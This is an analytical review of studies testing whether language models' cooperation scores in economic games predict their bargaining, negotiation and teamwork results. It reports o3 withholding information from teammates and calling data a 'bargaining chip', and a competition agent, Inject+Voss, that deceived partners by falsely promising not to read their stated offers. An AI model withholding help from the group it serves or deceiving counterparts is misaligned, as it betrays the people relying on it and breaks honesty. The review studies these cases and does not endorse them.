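Even if a cooperation score did predict bargaining, it might soon be out of date. Affonso found large changes between successive models from the same developer. Cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash line, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3.

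Cooperation fell by a factor of eight between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Affonso describes the fall at OpenAI as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller type of model. A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50 to 94 per cent. That is less than double, whereas Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

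The trends don't hold for every model, either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports another experiment, in which GPT-5.4 was less cooperative than GPT-5.1, a model released less than six months earlier. The models played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow. GPT-5.4 always took the larger share from the third of six turns onwards. Across all the models tested, play depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the type of prompt. A model may therefore behave fairly consistently even though its successor behaves differently.

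Cooperation scores drift between model versions, so old scores are useless for new models, but cooperation may still predict negotiation performance. If GPT-5 Mini cooperates less than GPT-4o Mini and also negotiates worse, the difference in their scores has correctly predicted the difference in negotiation. Comparing successive models would also hold the developer constant, and the data from the 16-model experiment are already sufficient to do this for bargaining demands.

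### From one game to another

A few other researchers have compared the same models across several games. This is a weaker test than negotiation, but it is useful because a score that doesn't predict how a model plays another short game is unlikely to predict how it handles a long negotiation.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on standard games. Both players cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 77 per cent of the games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do very badly if neither does. Chicken partly resembles hard bargaining, where there is no deal if both sides hold out. Models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma were somewhat more likely to defect in Chicken too, which is some evidence that a common disposition affects play in both games.

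*M3-BENCH* (2026) includes the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Across the 11 language models tested, the first of the three scores listed for each game correlates at about 0.95 between the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. These scores look more like grades for quality of play than rates of cooperation, since a simple tit-for-tat program gets only 79 in the prisoner's dilemma while the models get 86 to 97. The correlation could therefore arise because the same models play both games well, whether or not they are cooperative.

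A change of format can also shift behaviour in one direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from separate questions, then used them to predict choices in the final round of several games. Every model earned more for itself in every game than its estimated preferences implied. If all models became more selfish by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the two measures could still be correlated, but the first measure would not accurately predict how generous a particular model would be.

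### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that came closer to the comparison needed here. Twenty-five teams competed in late 2024, entering agents that had to deal with unfamiliar partners and situations. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and teams could change only the code and prompts around it, so differences between models can't explain the results.

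The agents faced five types of scenario, all in ordinary language. In one, contestants on a reality show talked and then played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too. In another, merchants haggled over the price of fruit. In a third, the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers satisfied. In the other two, friends chose a pub and workers decided whether to strike.

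The same agents played social dilemmas, bargained over a price and negotiated an alliance. The alliance scenario is the closest to a multi-issue negotiation, so correlating the agents' reality-show scores with their alliance scores would test the claim, though on a small scale. But Smith and colleagues report only each agent's average across scenarios and each scenario's average across agents. They have released the agents and scenarios, so other researchers could run the comparison.

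One study used agents' scores in some runs to predict their scores in others. Its statistical model assigned each agent a set of abilities, such as persuasion and negotiation, and matched these to the demands of each scenario. Overall, the model beat a baseline that always guessed the agent's own average, but it did worse for some agents. Some of its success may also come from accounting for which scenarios were hard for every agent.

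Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts and rate the agents on traits such as fairness and empathy. Agents with higher ratings tended to earn more, but this is weak evidence that cooperation scores predict how well agents negotiate. The organisers had designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains, which made cooperation profitable. The ratings were also based on the agents' conduct in the contest itself, and a test of prediction would need scores from outside the contest.

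The final gives some idea of how well rankings carry over to new partners. The organisers first rated all the agents with the Elo system used in chess, then had the top five and a baseline agent play one another.

| | Rating before the final | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
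| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 |

The agent that led before the final finished last, below the baseline. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.14. Three other ranking methods place megamind fourth among the finalists, which raises the correlation to 0.26.

Neither figure is strong evidence with only six agents, especially because the top five were so close in the first ranking. First place led fifth by 26 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 54 per cent of the time. The order may have changed because some agents were better suited to the new opponents, or only because the differences in the first ranking were too small to be reliable.

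The winning team had told its agent to look for common ground with the others while keeping its own expected profit in mind. Dual concern theory recommends a similar combination of concerns, though one winner is weak evidence. Engineering probably mattered a good deal too. Among the 20 teams that answered a survey, those that rated their programming skills higher finished higher (a correlation of −0.81 with finishing place), but knowledge of game theory did not help.

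### How much 25 agents can show

By coincidence, the survey and the contest each have 25 agents. Suppose someone calculated the missing correlation in either one and got 0.30. To find the margin of error, statisticians first transform the correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The Fisher transformation turns a correlation of 0.30 into 0.31, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(25 − 3), or 0.21, for 25 agents. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and transforming back gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.62. The true correlation could be slightly negative, or strong enough to be very useful. If it were 0.30, a study with 25 agents would find a statistically significant result less than one time in three. Raising that to four times in five would take about 85 agents.

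Measurement error would also weaken the correlation, as it does in the research on human games. If the cooperation score had a reliability of 0.6 and the negotiation result had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32.

Affonso's cooperation scores are more reliable than that in one respect. The stronger models' scores have margins of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, small compared with differences of up to 70 points between models. But those margins account only for variation when the same prompts are repeated. Affonso planned to vary the story, the stated goal and the model's personality, but didn't do so at scale. Such changes have changed cooperation a lot in other experiments.

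The bargaining results are probably less reliable because each of the nine stronger models had at most about a dozen bargaining trials, judging by the number of programs it could meet. In longer negotiations, models may also produce invalid outputs. In *PieArena*, 94.1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's outputs were valid in single-issue bargaining but only 55.4 per cent in multi-issue scenarios. A result based on about half of a model's attempts is noisy, and it may be biased if failures are more common in difficult negotiations.

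A correlation also can't be calculated if every model has the same cooperation score, as happens when they all defect in a one-shot game. The recent models nearly all did so in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. Including the older GPT-4o, which was the exception, would make the calculation possible, but the result would only reflect how GPT-4o differs from the other models.

A smaller loss of variation also weakens the correlation. Suppose cooperation and negotiation results correlate at 0.5 across all models, but a researcher happens to choose models whose cooperation scores vary only a quarter as much. The expected correlation falls to about 0.14. The four most cooperative Claude models are an extreme case. Their scores range only from 69.0 to 71.5 per cent, so a researcher could learn little about the value of cooperativeness by comparing them.

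### Models from the same developer

The calculations so far treat each model as a separate case, but models from the same developer share training data and methods. In Affonso's survey, 20 of the 25 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *GT-HarmBench* found that developers ranked in a consistent order, with Anthropic's models achieving the best joint outcomes on average. Meta's models came second, although its only model in Affonso's survey cooperated just 19.9 per cent of the time.

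If models from the same developer tend to resemble each other in both cooperation and negotiation, the sample is effectively smaller. A common approximation is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂)

where n is the number of models, m is the size of the family that the average model belongs to, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between models in the same family on the two measures. For the 25 models, m is about 5.7. If both within-family correlations were 0.5, the survey would be worth about 11 independent models, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.4 for 25 independent ones.

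It is uncertain how strongly developers shape their models' cooperation, though Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor. In the supplement's figures, differences between developers account for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores. But sorting 25 random scores into groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average, and the excess isn't statistically significant. OpenAI's models alone score from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent.

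Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) also argues, in *Not a Monolith*, that developers determine how cooperative their models are. One model from each of four Chinese developers wrote strategies in prose for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and an outside model turned them into code so that differences in coding ability would not affect the results. The strategies then competed in simulated populations where successful ones spread. Aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average across the four models was 5 per cent, the same as for Western models. This is good evidence against treating Chinese models as one group, but with only one model from each developer, the experiment can't distinguish the developer's influence from the peculiarities of a particular model.

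### Capability as a common cause

More capable models often bargain better. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) had models haggle as buyers and sellers. Models with higher scores on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics generally won more often and got better prices, although the relationship was far from perfect.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison because it tests two sizes of the same model. The players had to divide a set of items without talking, and lost points when both claimed the same one. GPT-oss-120B earned more than GPT-oss-20B, both for itself and for the two players combined. It kept this advantage when the prompt told the models to be greedy or cooperative. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve their results.

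*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found biases in how leading models negotiate and argues that general improvements in capability won't guarantee rational and fair outcomes. If so, a measure of disposition, such as a cooperation score, might predict differences in outcomes that capability doesn't explain.

More capable models were more cooperative in some experiments but not in others. In *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, larger models in a series defected less than smaller ones. The tournament used repeated games, which give a capable model a selfish reason to cooperate. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, the newer and stronger models defected more. In Affonso's survey, switching on step-by-step reasoning improved strategic play in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but changed their cooperation by no more than 2 points.

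This disagreement matters because the same raw correlation can mean opposite things. To remove the effect of capability, a researcher would calculate

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between cooperation and negotiation results, r₁₃ the correlation between cooperation and capability, and r₂₃ the correlation between negotiation results and capability. Suppose r₁₂ is 0.30 and r₂₃ is 0.6. If capable models cooperate more, with r₁₃ at 0.5, the partial correlation is zero and the cooperation score adds nothing. If capable models cooperate less, with r₁₃ at −0.5, it is about 0.87, and the score would be an excellent predictor among equally capable models. Affonso writes that capability benchmarks can't reveal a model's strategic disposition, but reports no benchmark scores beside the cooperation scores, so the published tables don't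 show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

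## Game behaviour as a predictor of teamwork

The best evidence that game scores can predict more complex behaviour comes from a study of teamwork. Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models play six group games. Teams of agents running on the same models then wrote scientific reports. Some game scores predicted the quality of the reports even after the researchers controlled for the models' general capability. Scores used to predict how well agents negotiate would need to pass the same check.

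### Six games and a shared budget

In the standard version of each game, ten players form two groups of five.

- Weakest link. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If all choose 10, each earns 10. If one chooses 0, the others lose 10.
- Shared pool. Each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever is left triples, and all ten players split it. They get 30 each if nobody takes anything and 10 each if everyone takes the maximum, but a token left in the pool returns only 0.3 to the player who left it.
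- Shared pool with fines. After the same first stage, players can pay 1 token to take 2 away from someone else.
- Collective risk. The players must pay in 100 tokens between them over ten rounds. If they fall short, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses their savings.
- Team production. Players withdraw units from a common pool to work with, at a cost to themselves, and all ten earn a bonus if both teams produce enough.
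- Public goods. Each player divides 10 tokens between keeping them, a group pot that doubles and a global pot that grows by half.

Four teams worked in sequence to produce the reports. One described a dataset, one modelled it, one evaluated the model and one wrote the paper. Each team had two or three agents, who could send messages and leave files for other teams. All but the writing team could also run code. The teams paid for their words from one shared budget of between $0.50 and $10. GPT-5.4 mini, which took no part in the games or the teams, graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. A Gemini model also graded some of the reports, and its grades correlated with GPT-5.4 mini's at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness but only 0.59 for accuracy.

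### From game scores to report scores

The statistical model has two levels. The first allows for noise in the game scores. If model i averages ȳ in game g, the analysis treats ȳ as a noisy reading of an underlying tendency θ:

ȳᵢg = θᵢg + measurement error

Erratic play makes a model's measurement error large, so the analysis pulls the θ of erratic models towards the average of all models in that game and leaves the θ of consistent models roughly unchanged.

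The second level uses those tendencies to predict how model i's report scores under condition k, meaning a particular task, budget, team size and style of prompt:

outcomeᵢₖ = a + Σ b_g × θᵢg + effects of condition k + effects of model i's capability + errorᵢₖ

Capability here means model size, whether the model reasons at length before answering, and scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics. Because both levels are computed together, the predictions reflect the uncertainty in the game scores.

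The table gives the coefficients b for all 41 models. Each coefficient is the change in the outcome (scored from 0 to 1) associated with a one standard deviation increase in game score.

| | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (effort) | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Shared pool (amount taken) | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Shared pool with fines (amount taken) | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
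| Collective risk (amount paid in) | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Team production (amount withdrawn) | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Withdrawal in the team-production game predicts worse reports on all three measures. For each of the other five games, the association is positive for some measures and negative for others. All the 95 per cent intervals exclude zero except the one for the association between the shared pool and completeness.

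Models that take more from the shared pool, which is the selfish choice, tend to write higher-quality reports. Those that put more effort into the weakest-link game, which is the cooperative choice, tend to write less complete ones. These results therefore don't show that cooperative models write better reports. Averaging the six games into one cooperation score would combine tendencies that predict opposite outcomes.

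A game takes less time and fewer tokens than a report, by factors of 67 and 38 according to Kumar and colleagues. However, the run times they measured differ by a factor of only about seven, at 1.5 minutes for a game and 10.4 for a report. They found that a stable score takes about 20 runs, so running all six games 20 times, one after another, would take three hours, as long as about 17 reports.

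The saving in tokens seems more certain. A stable score is estimated to take under 1,000 tokens, counting only what the model writes. A report takes a median of about 30,000 tokens counted the same way, or about 164,000 including what the agents read.

### Forty-one cases

The coefficients come from 3,473 conditions, but each model has the same game scores in all of its conditions. The effective sample for testing whether game scores predict teamwork is therefore 41 models.

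The prediction equation doesn't allow for this. It has one error term, which varies from condition to condition, and none for the model. If a model writes well-organised reports for some reason the equation leaves out, its results rise in all of its conditions (about 85 for the average model), and the analysis counts each condition as separate evidence. Kumar and colleagues did include a term for each family of models when they analysed play in the games themselves.

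If the errors for the same model correlate at 0.3, a modest figure invented for illustration, the intervals should be roughly five times as wide (√(1 + 84 × 0.3) ≈ 5.1). The interval for team production and accuracy would then include zero, as would all three intervals for the weakest-link game. Team production would still predict lower quality (roughly −0.23 to −0.09) and lower completeness (−0.34 to −0.12).

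Some coefficients change sign between the larger version of the analysis and a smaller one with 34 models and 1,462 conditions. The coefficients for weakest-link effort are +0.091 for quality and +0.150 for completeness in the smaller version, but −0.039 and −0.096 in the larger one. For completeness, the coefficient for the shared pool with fines is −0.578 in the smaller version and +0.311 in the larger one. These results are reported as credible in both versions. The larger version has more models and adds a control for mathematics, but results that reverse so easily are a poor basis for choosing an agent. Withdrawal in team production has a negative coefficient for every outcome in both versions.

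The results for the two shared-pool games need careful interpretation because the games' first stages are almost identical. Their coefficients for quality, +0.651 and −0.520, are both very large for a scale from 0 to 1. A model one standard deviation above average in the first game and one below average in the second would have a predicted quality gain of 1.17, which is more than the whole scale.

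Large coefficients with opposite signs are typical when two predictors carry nearly the same information. Models that take a lot in one game probably also take a lot in the other, and if so, the data provide little information about either game separately. The sum of the two coefficients is more stable, and a model one standard deviation above average in both games has a predicted gain in quality of 0.13 in the 41-model analysis and 0.20 in the 34-model one.

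In the larger analysis, taking a lot despite the threat of fines is associated with more complete reports. This does not fit the interpretation of Kumar and colleagues, who attribute the difference between the two games to sensitivity to punishment. They see a model that takes a lot when nobody can object as productive, and one that takes a lot despite the fines as ignoring its partners.

They also checked whether the report scores had influenced the estimates of game behaviour, which can happen when an analysis computes both together. When they estimated the game tendencies first, on their own, every coefficient kept its sign. The quality coefficient for the shared pool with fines halved, from −0.520 to −0.261, and the one for the pool without fines fell from +0.651 to +0.418. The team production coefficient changed much less, from −0.162 to −0.129.

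Capability may still explain part of what remains. The equation has 11 predictors that describe the model but covers only 41 models, and at least one predictor, the mathematics score, looks unreliable. Qwen3.5 9B scores 51.2 on the mathematics test while the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B scores 55.2, yet on general knowledge the larger model leads by 82.5 to 24.7. A control with errors like this removes only some of the effect of capability. Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a predictive association, not a causal one, because an unmeasured ability could drive both the game scores and the reports.

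### What withdrawal means

The most consistent predictor, withdrawal in the team-production game, has a misleading name, because withdrawing units is how a player contributes to the team. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a 200-unit pool and loses 1 point for each. A team's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, multiplied by one-tenth of each member's withdrawal in turn. If both teams produce at least 50, all ten players earn 20 points.

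When everyone withdraws 5 units, each team produces about 23 and nobody earns the bonus. When everyone withdraws 6, each team produces about 54, and each player earns the bonus and ends with 14 points. Withdrawing 10 also earns the bonus but leaves each player with only 10 points. Kumar and colleagues list withdrawing nothing as the selfish choice.

So withdrawals up to 6 are a contribution, and anything beyond that is mostly waste. We can't tell from a single coefficient whether the models with worse reports were wasteful or contributing more. The game also isn't a social dilemma once the players reach 6, because a player who then cuts back to 5 lowers the team's output to about 46, and everyone, including that player, loses the bonus.

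One possible explanation is that high withdrawals are a sign that a model doesn't understand the games. Several small models chose numbers near the maximum whether it helped the group or not. They put in almost full effort in the weakest-link game, took almost everything they could from the shared pool, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round to the collective-risk fund, where a fair share was about 1.25. A model that picks a large number every time will probably also write a weak report, and its benchmark scores may not fully reflect the problem.

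The size of the shared budget had no credible effect on any of the three outcomes, which counts against another explanation, that wasteful models use up the budget before the report is finished. At the prices the teams paid, a run with the median amounts of reading and writing would cost about 15 cents, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents, the smallest budget. Most teams therefore had little reason to compete for money, so the reports tested how they shared work more than how they shared a scarce resource.

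### Changing how agents think about their partners

Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing agents on the same model. They prompted some to consider what the other agents might be thinking, which psychologists call theory of mind, and gave the rest the ordinary prompt. In the games, the theory-of-mind prompt brought play slightly closer to the best joint outcome, by about a sixth of a standard deviation of the unexplained variation.

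In the 41-model analysis, the same prompt raised the completeness of the reports by 0.023 and made no credible difference to accuracy or quality. In the smaller analysis, it made no credible difference to any of the three. If cooperative play and good teamwork had a common cause that a prompt could change, the reports should have improved more generally. The test is weak, though, because the prompt changed play in the games very little. The prompt also made no significant difference to how often teams passed work to one another.

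Agents got better results in both settings when they wrote profiles of their partners. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues had agents rate each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, four about warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four about competence, such as reliability. The agents gave brief evidence for each rating, then consulted the profile before acting. The comparison agents saw the same history and reasoned step by step, but wrote no profile.

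In the games, Qwen3 8B, a small model, played 50 rounds against scripted partners. In the stag hunt, where cooperating pays only if the partner also cooperates, its payoff was 65 per cent below the optimum without profiles and 15 per cent below with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shortfall fell from 135 per cent of the optimal payoff without profiles to 78 per cent with them.

These gains came from better replies, which are not always more cooperative. The prisoner's dilemma in the experiment has an extra rule that a partner's move can fail. Confessing is best against a partner whose moves succeed, whatever that partner chooses, but staying silent is best if the partner's moves fail. The most profitable choice therefore depends on the partner's competence rather than its warmth, and an agent could improve its play by cooperating less.

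The same method helped teams of Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini agents in several longer tasks, but hardly at all in bargaining. The table gives average task scores over 100 runs, with each model writing its own profiles.

| | Qwen3 8B, no profiles | Qwen3 8B, profiles | GPT-4o mini, no profiles | GPT-4o mini, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with a central planner | 45.8 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 |
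| Research proposal | 62.8 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) | 43.3 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 29.5 |
| Bargaining | 59.1 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 57.0 |

Qwen's profiles helped agents running on either model more than GPT-4o mini's did, probably because GPT-4o mini rated nearly everyone favourably. But no combination of models raised the bargaining score by more than 1.7 points, and Qwen agents scored lower in bargaining with GPT-4o mini's profiles than with none.

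Understanding a partner can thus improve both game play and teamwork, at least in two small models. But it is a capability rather than a disposition to cooperate. It also did little for bargaining in this experiment, much as in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

### When helping is free

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent has a reason to defect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help each other without that reason. Ten agents running on the same model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy. The prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group.

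A simple policy of asking for everything, sending whatever others ask for and submitting immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight models tested, all now superseded, completed between 6 per cent (GPT-4.1 mini) and 79 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of that number. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50 per cent. The models' results barely correlated with a general capability rating (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

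Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of each exchange. Automating the replies to requests tests competence, because a model only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. Automating the requests tests willingness to help, because the model only has to send what it is asked for. The table gives results as percentages of the optimum.

| | Normal play | System answers requests | System makes requests |
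|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 26 | 86 |

The results for o3 are consistent with a model that can do the work but withholds information. Its private notes support this, since 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It described one piece of information as a bargaining chip, although nobody in the task had anything to bargain over. Adding a bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled its output.

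The case against o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95 per cent of requests in normal play but did far worse when the system made the requests for everyone. It may have struggled with the number of requests or treated automatic ones differently. Either way, the automated test didn't measure the same behaviour as normal play.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in normal play, but Flash mostly failed to ask for what it needed, while o3 mostly failed to give. No single score would have separated these problems. A prisoner's dilemma score might not reveal either one, because it measures what an agent does when helping lowers its own payoff and no one has to ask for help.

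### From teamwork to negotiation

Teamwork resembles multi-issue negotiation in several ways. The agents talk over many turns, none starts with all the information, and everyone benefits when they combine what they know. Telling a teammate which data are missing is like telling a counterpart which term matters most. To that extent, an agent that works well in a team might also help to find a trade across issues.

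But negotiators also have opposed interests, unlike the agents in the science teams. Every agent in a team was working towards the same report, and none could earn more by letting another earn less. They had no reservation values or reason to hold out for better terms, so an agent that accepted every sensible suggestion would probably have done well. A negotiator who did the same could end up like Firm B in the workshop example, which got a surplus of 2 from the hard bargain when the trade would have given it 30.

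Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, show that prompting agents to be unkind, selfish and distrustful can matter a great deal in some tasks and little in others. In coding, the agents argued much more, but three of the four models completed about as much of the work as before. In open-ended research, GPT-4o's average fell from 10.5 completed milestones to 3.5, while Claude Sonnet 4's did not fall. In bargaining over a price, the three models that normally reached some deals reached almost none.

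Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires at the end. A program has to meet the same formal requirements however rudely the agents writing it treated each other. A deal requires one party to accept the other's offer, so unwillingness to agree directly affects the result. Disposition could therefore matter more in negotiation than in some kinds of teamwork, leaving more for a cooperation score to predict. Their hostile wording exaggerated the effect, though, and milder instructions to be direct and sceptical reduced agreements by less.

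Kumar and colleagues gave each report one score for the whole team, so the nearest equivalent in negotiation is joint surplus. Even a fully reliable link between game behaviour and these scores would not show whether the games predict the surplus an agent wins for itself. Every agent in a team also ran on the same model, so the results have the usual limits of self-play.

Different agents could also do best on the two kinds of surplus. An agent that guards information as o3 did is a poor teammate and may prevent both sides from finding a good trade. But it may learn enough from a frank counterpart to claim most of the value for itself.

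## Experiments that make agents more cooperative and measure their deals

Comparisons between models can't easily separate a model's disposition from its capability and training. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving a single model different instructions. If GPT-4o makes better deals when instructed to be warm than when instructed to be cold, the instructions probably caused the difference, because the developer, training data and underlying ability are the same in both cases.

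However, such an experiment tests the effect of telling a model to behave in a certain way, while cooperation scores measure the model's own choices in a game, which may reveal something else. A model told to be kind may write friendlier messages without giving up any points, or it may treat the instruction as a request for a deal on any terms. To link these results to cooperation scores, researchers would also have to test the same instructed agents in a social dilemma game, and none of the experiments below did that.

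### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes by far the largest experiment, a competition at MIT. People from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair and the terms of a job and a rental. The job and the rental each involved several issues, so agents could concede on one issue to gain on another. In each round, every agent met every other agent in both roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations, each played once with no later meeting.

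GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own case, for example with an ambitious first offer. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

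The table shows how results changed with 50 more points of warmth, using regressions that hold the agent's dominance and both of the partner's ratings constant. An agent that reached no deal got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points in the other two, where the maximum was 3,500.

| | Table | Chair | Job | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result, all negotiations | +$6.00 | +$3.00 | +112 points | +228 points |
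| Partner's result, all negotiations | +$13.50 | +$4.50 | +149 points | +325 points |
| Own result, deals only | −$6.00 | −$1.00 | −33 points | −88 points |
| Partner's result, deals only | +$6.00 | +$1.50 | +41 points | +84 points |

Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more, and their partners' earnings rose even more. Within completed deals, warmer agents earned less and their partners gained roughly what they lost, though the loss on the chair was too small to be statistically significant. Warmth therefore raised joint surplus by producing more agreements. The rental figures imply about 12 more deals per 100 negotiations, from an average of 63.

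Warm agents showed little sign of finding better trades across issues. In the main analysis, warmth had no significant effect on the joint value of completed deals, but these deals differed so little that the test could hardly have detected one. The variation not explained by warmth and dominance was only about 2 per cent of the joint value of a typical job deal and 5 per cent of that of a typical rental deal.

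Partners' satisfaction followed the same pattern. Partners rated warm agents up to about half a point higher across all negotiations, but almost the same in those that ended in a deal. Nearly every completed deal got a rating close to 5.7, so the rating mostly reflected whether the agents had reached a deal.

Dominance had less consistent effects. Within completed deals, dominant agents claimed significantly more on the chair and in the job negotiation, but not on the table or the rental. Dominance did not significantly affect how often agents reached a deal.

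Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in points between individual negotiations, but averaging over an agent's 392 negotiations in each exercise removes most of the noise. Judging from the published figures, the two ratings then explain about a quarter of the differences between agents in the job and rental negotiations, a correlation of about 0.5. A measure of disposition can evidently predict a good deal about an agent's own surplus when the model is held constant. But this measure came from reading the agent's instructions, and a game score would have to recover the same information from a few moves.

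Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random. Warm prompts may also have been better in other ways, and the regressions control for dominance but not for prompt quality. One entry, Loser, was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, so its failures count as evidence against coldness. The organisers also told every agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the prompt, which probably made the prompts matter more than they would for an ordinary agent.

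### Warm agents that don't give way

The sample dialogues about the chair show how differently two warm agents can bargain. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120. Any price in between would benefit both and produce the same joint surplus of $80.

An agent called The Art of the Deal, with a warmth of 0 and a dominance of 100, had instructions to lie, attack and never settle. As the seller, it opened at $150 and refused the buyer's offer of $125, which was more than the shop price. It wouldn't go below $140, so the buyer left and both got nothing. According to GlobeNewswire, the agent struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it.

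Mr. Nice Guy had a warmth of 95 and a dominance of 20. It offered the chair at $100 and still lowered its price to $80 after the buyer said the shop charged $120. Therapist 2.0 had the same warmth but a dominance of 85. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all, but also to make an extreme first offer, hide its own alternatives and use whatever it learned to extract as much value as possible. It sold the chair for $126 and included a small cushion.

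These were single negotiations with different buyers, so the $46 gap may be partly due to luck. But the two prompts gave opposite advice about conceding, and the warmth rating didn't reflect the difference. Therapist 2.0 also did well across the competition, both for itself and for its partners. Still, agreement rates can hide poor outcomes for one side. In Therapist 2.0's chair deal, the buyer paid $6 more than the shop price, yet the deal counted as successful and the buyer as satisfied.

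The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for negotiations by writing out its objectives, the price at which it would walk away and the other side's likely priorities. It came first for points earned, second for partners' satisfaction and third for joint value. This suggests that planning can improve all three results at once, whereas warmth involved a trade-off within each deal.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, used deception to come second for value claimed, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for partners' satisfaction. It asked its partner to list three offers, from first to final, and falsely promised that it wouldn't see the answers. One buyer revealed that it would pay $120 for the chair, and Inject+Voss accepted that price, taking the whole surplus. A cooperative partner is an easy target for this trick because answering a request that looks harmless seems helpful.

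### The parallel with Axelrod's tournaments

Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their competition on Axelrod's tournaments, in which experts submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In GlobeNewswire's report, Vaccaro likens the success of warm agents in these negotiations to that of "nice" strategies in Axelrod's game. If the same quality wins in both settings, a game score might well predict how an agent negotiates.

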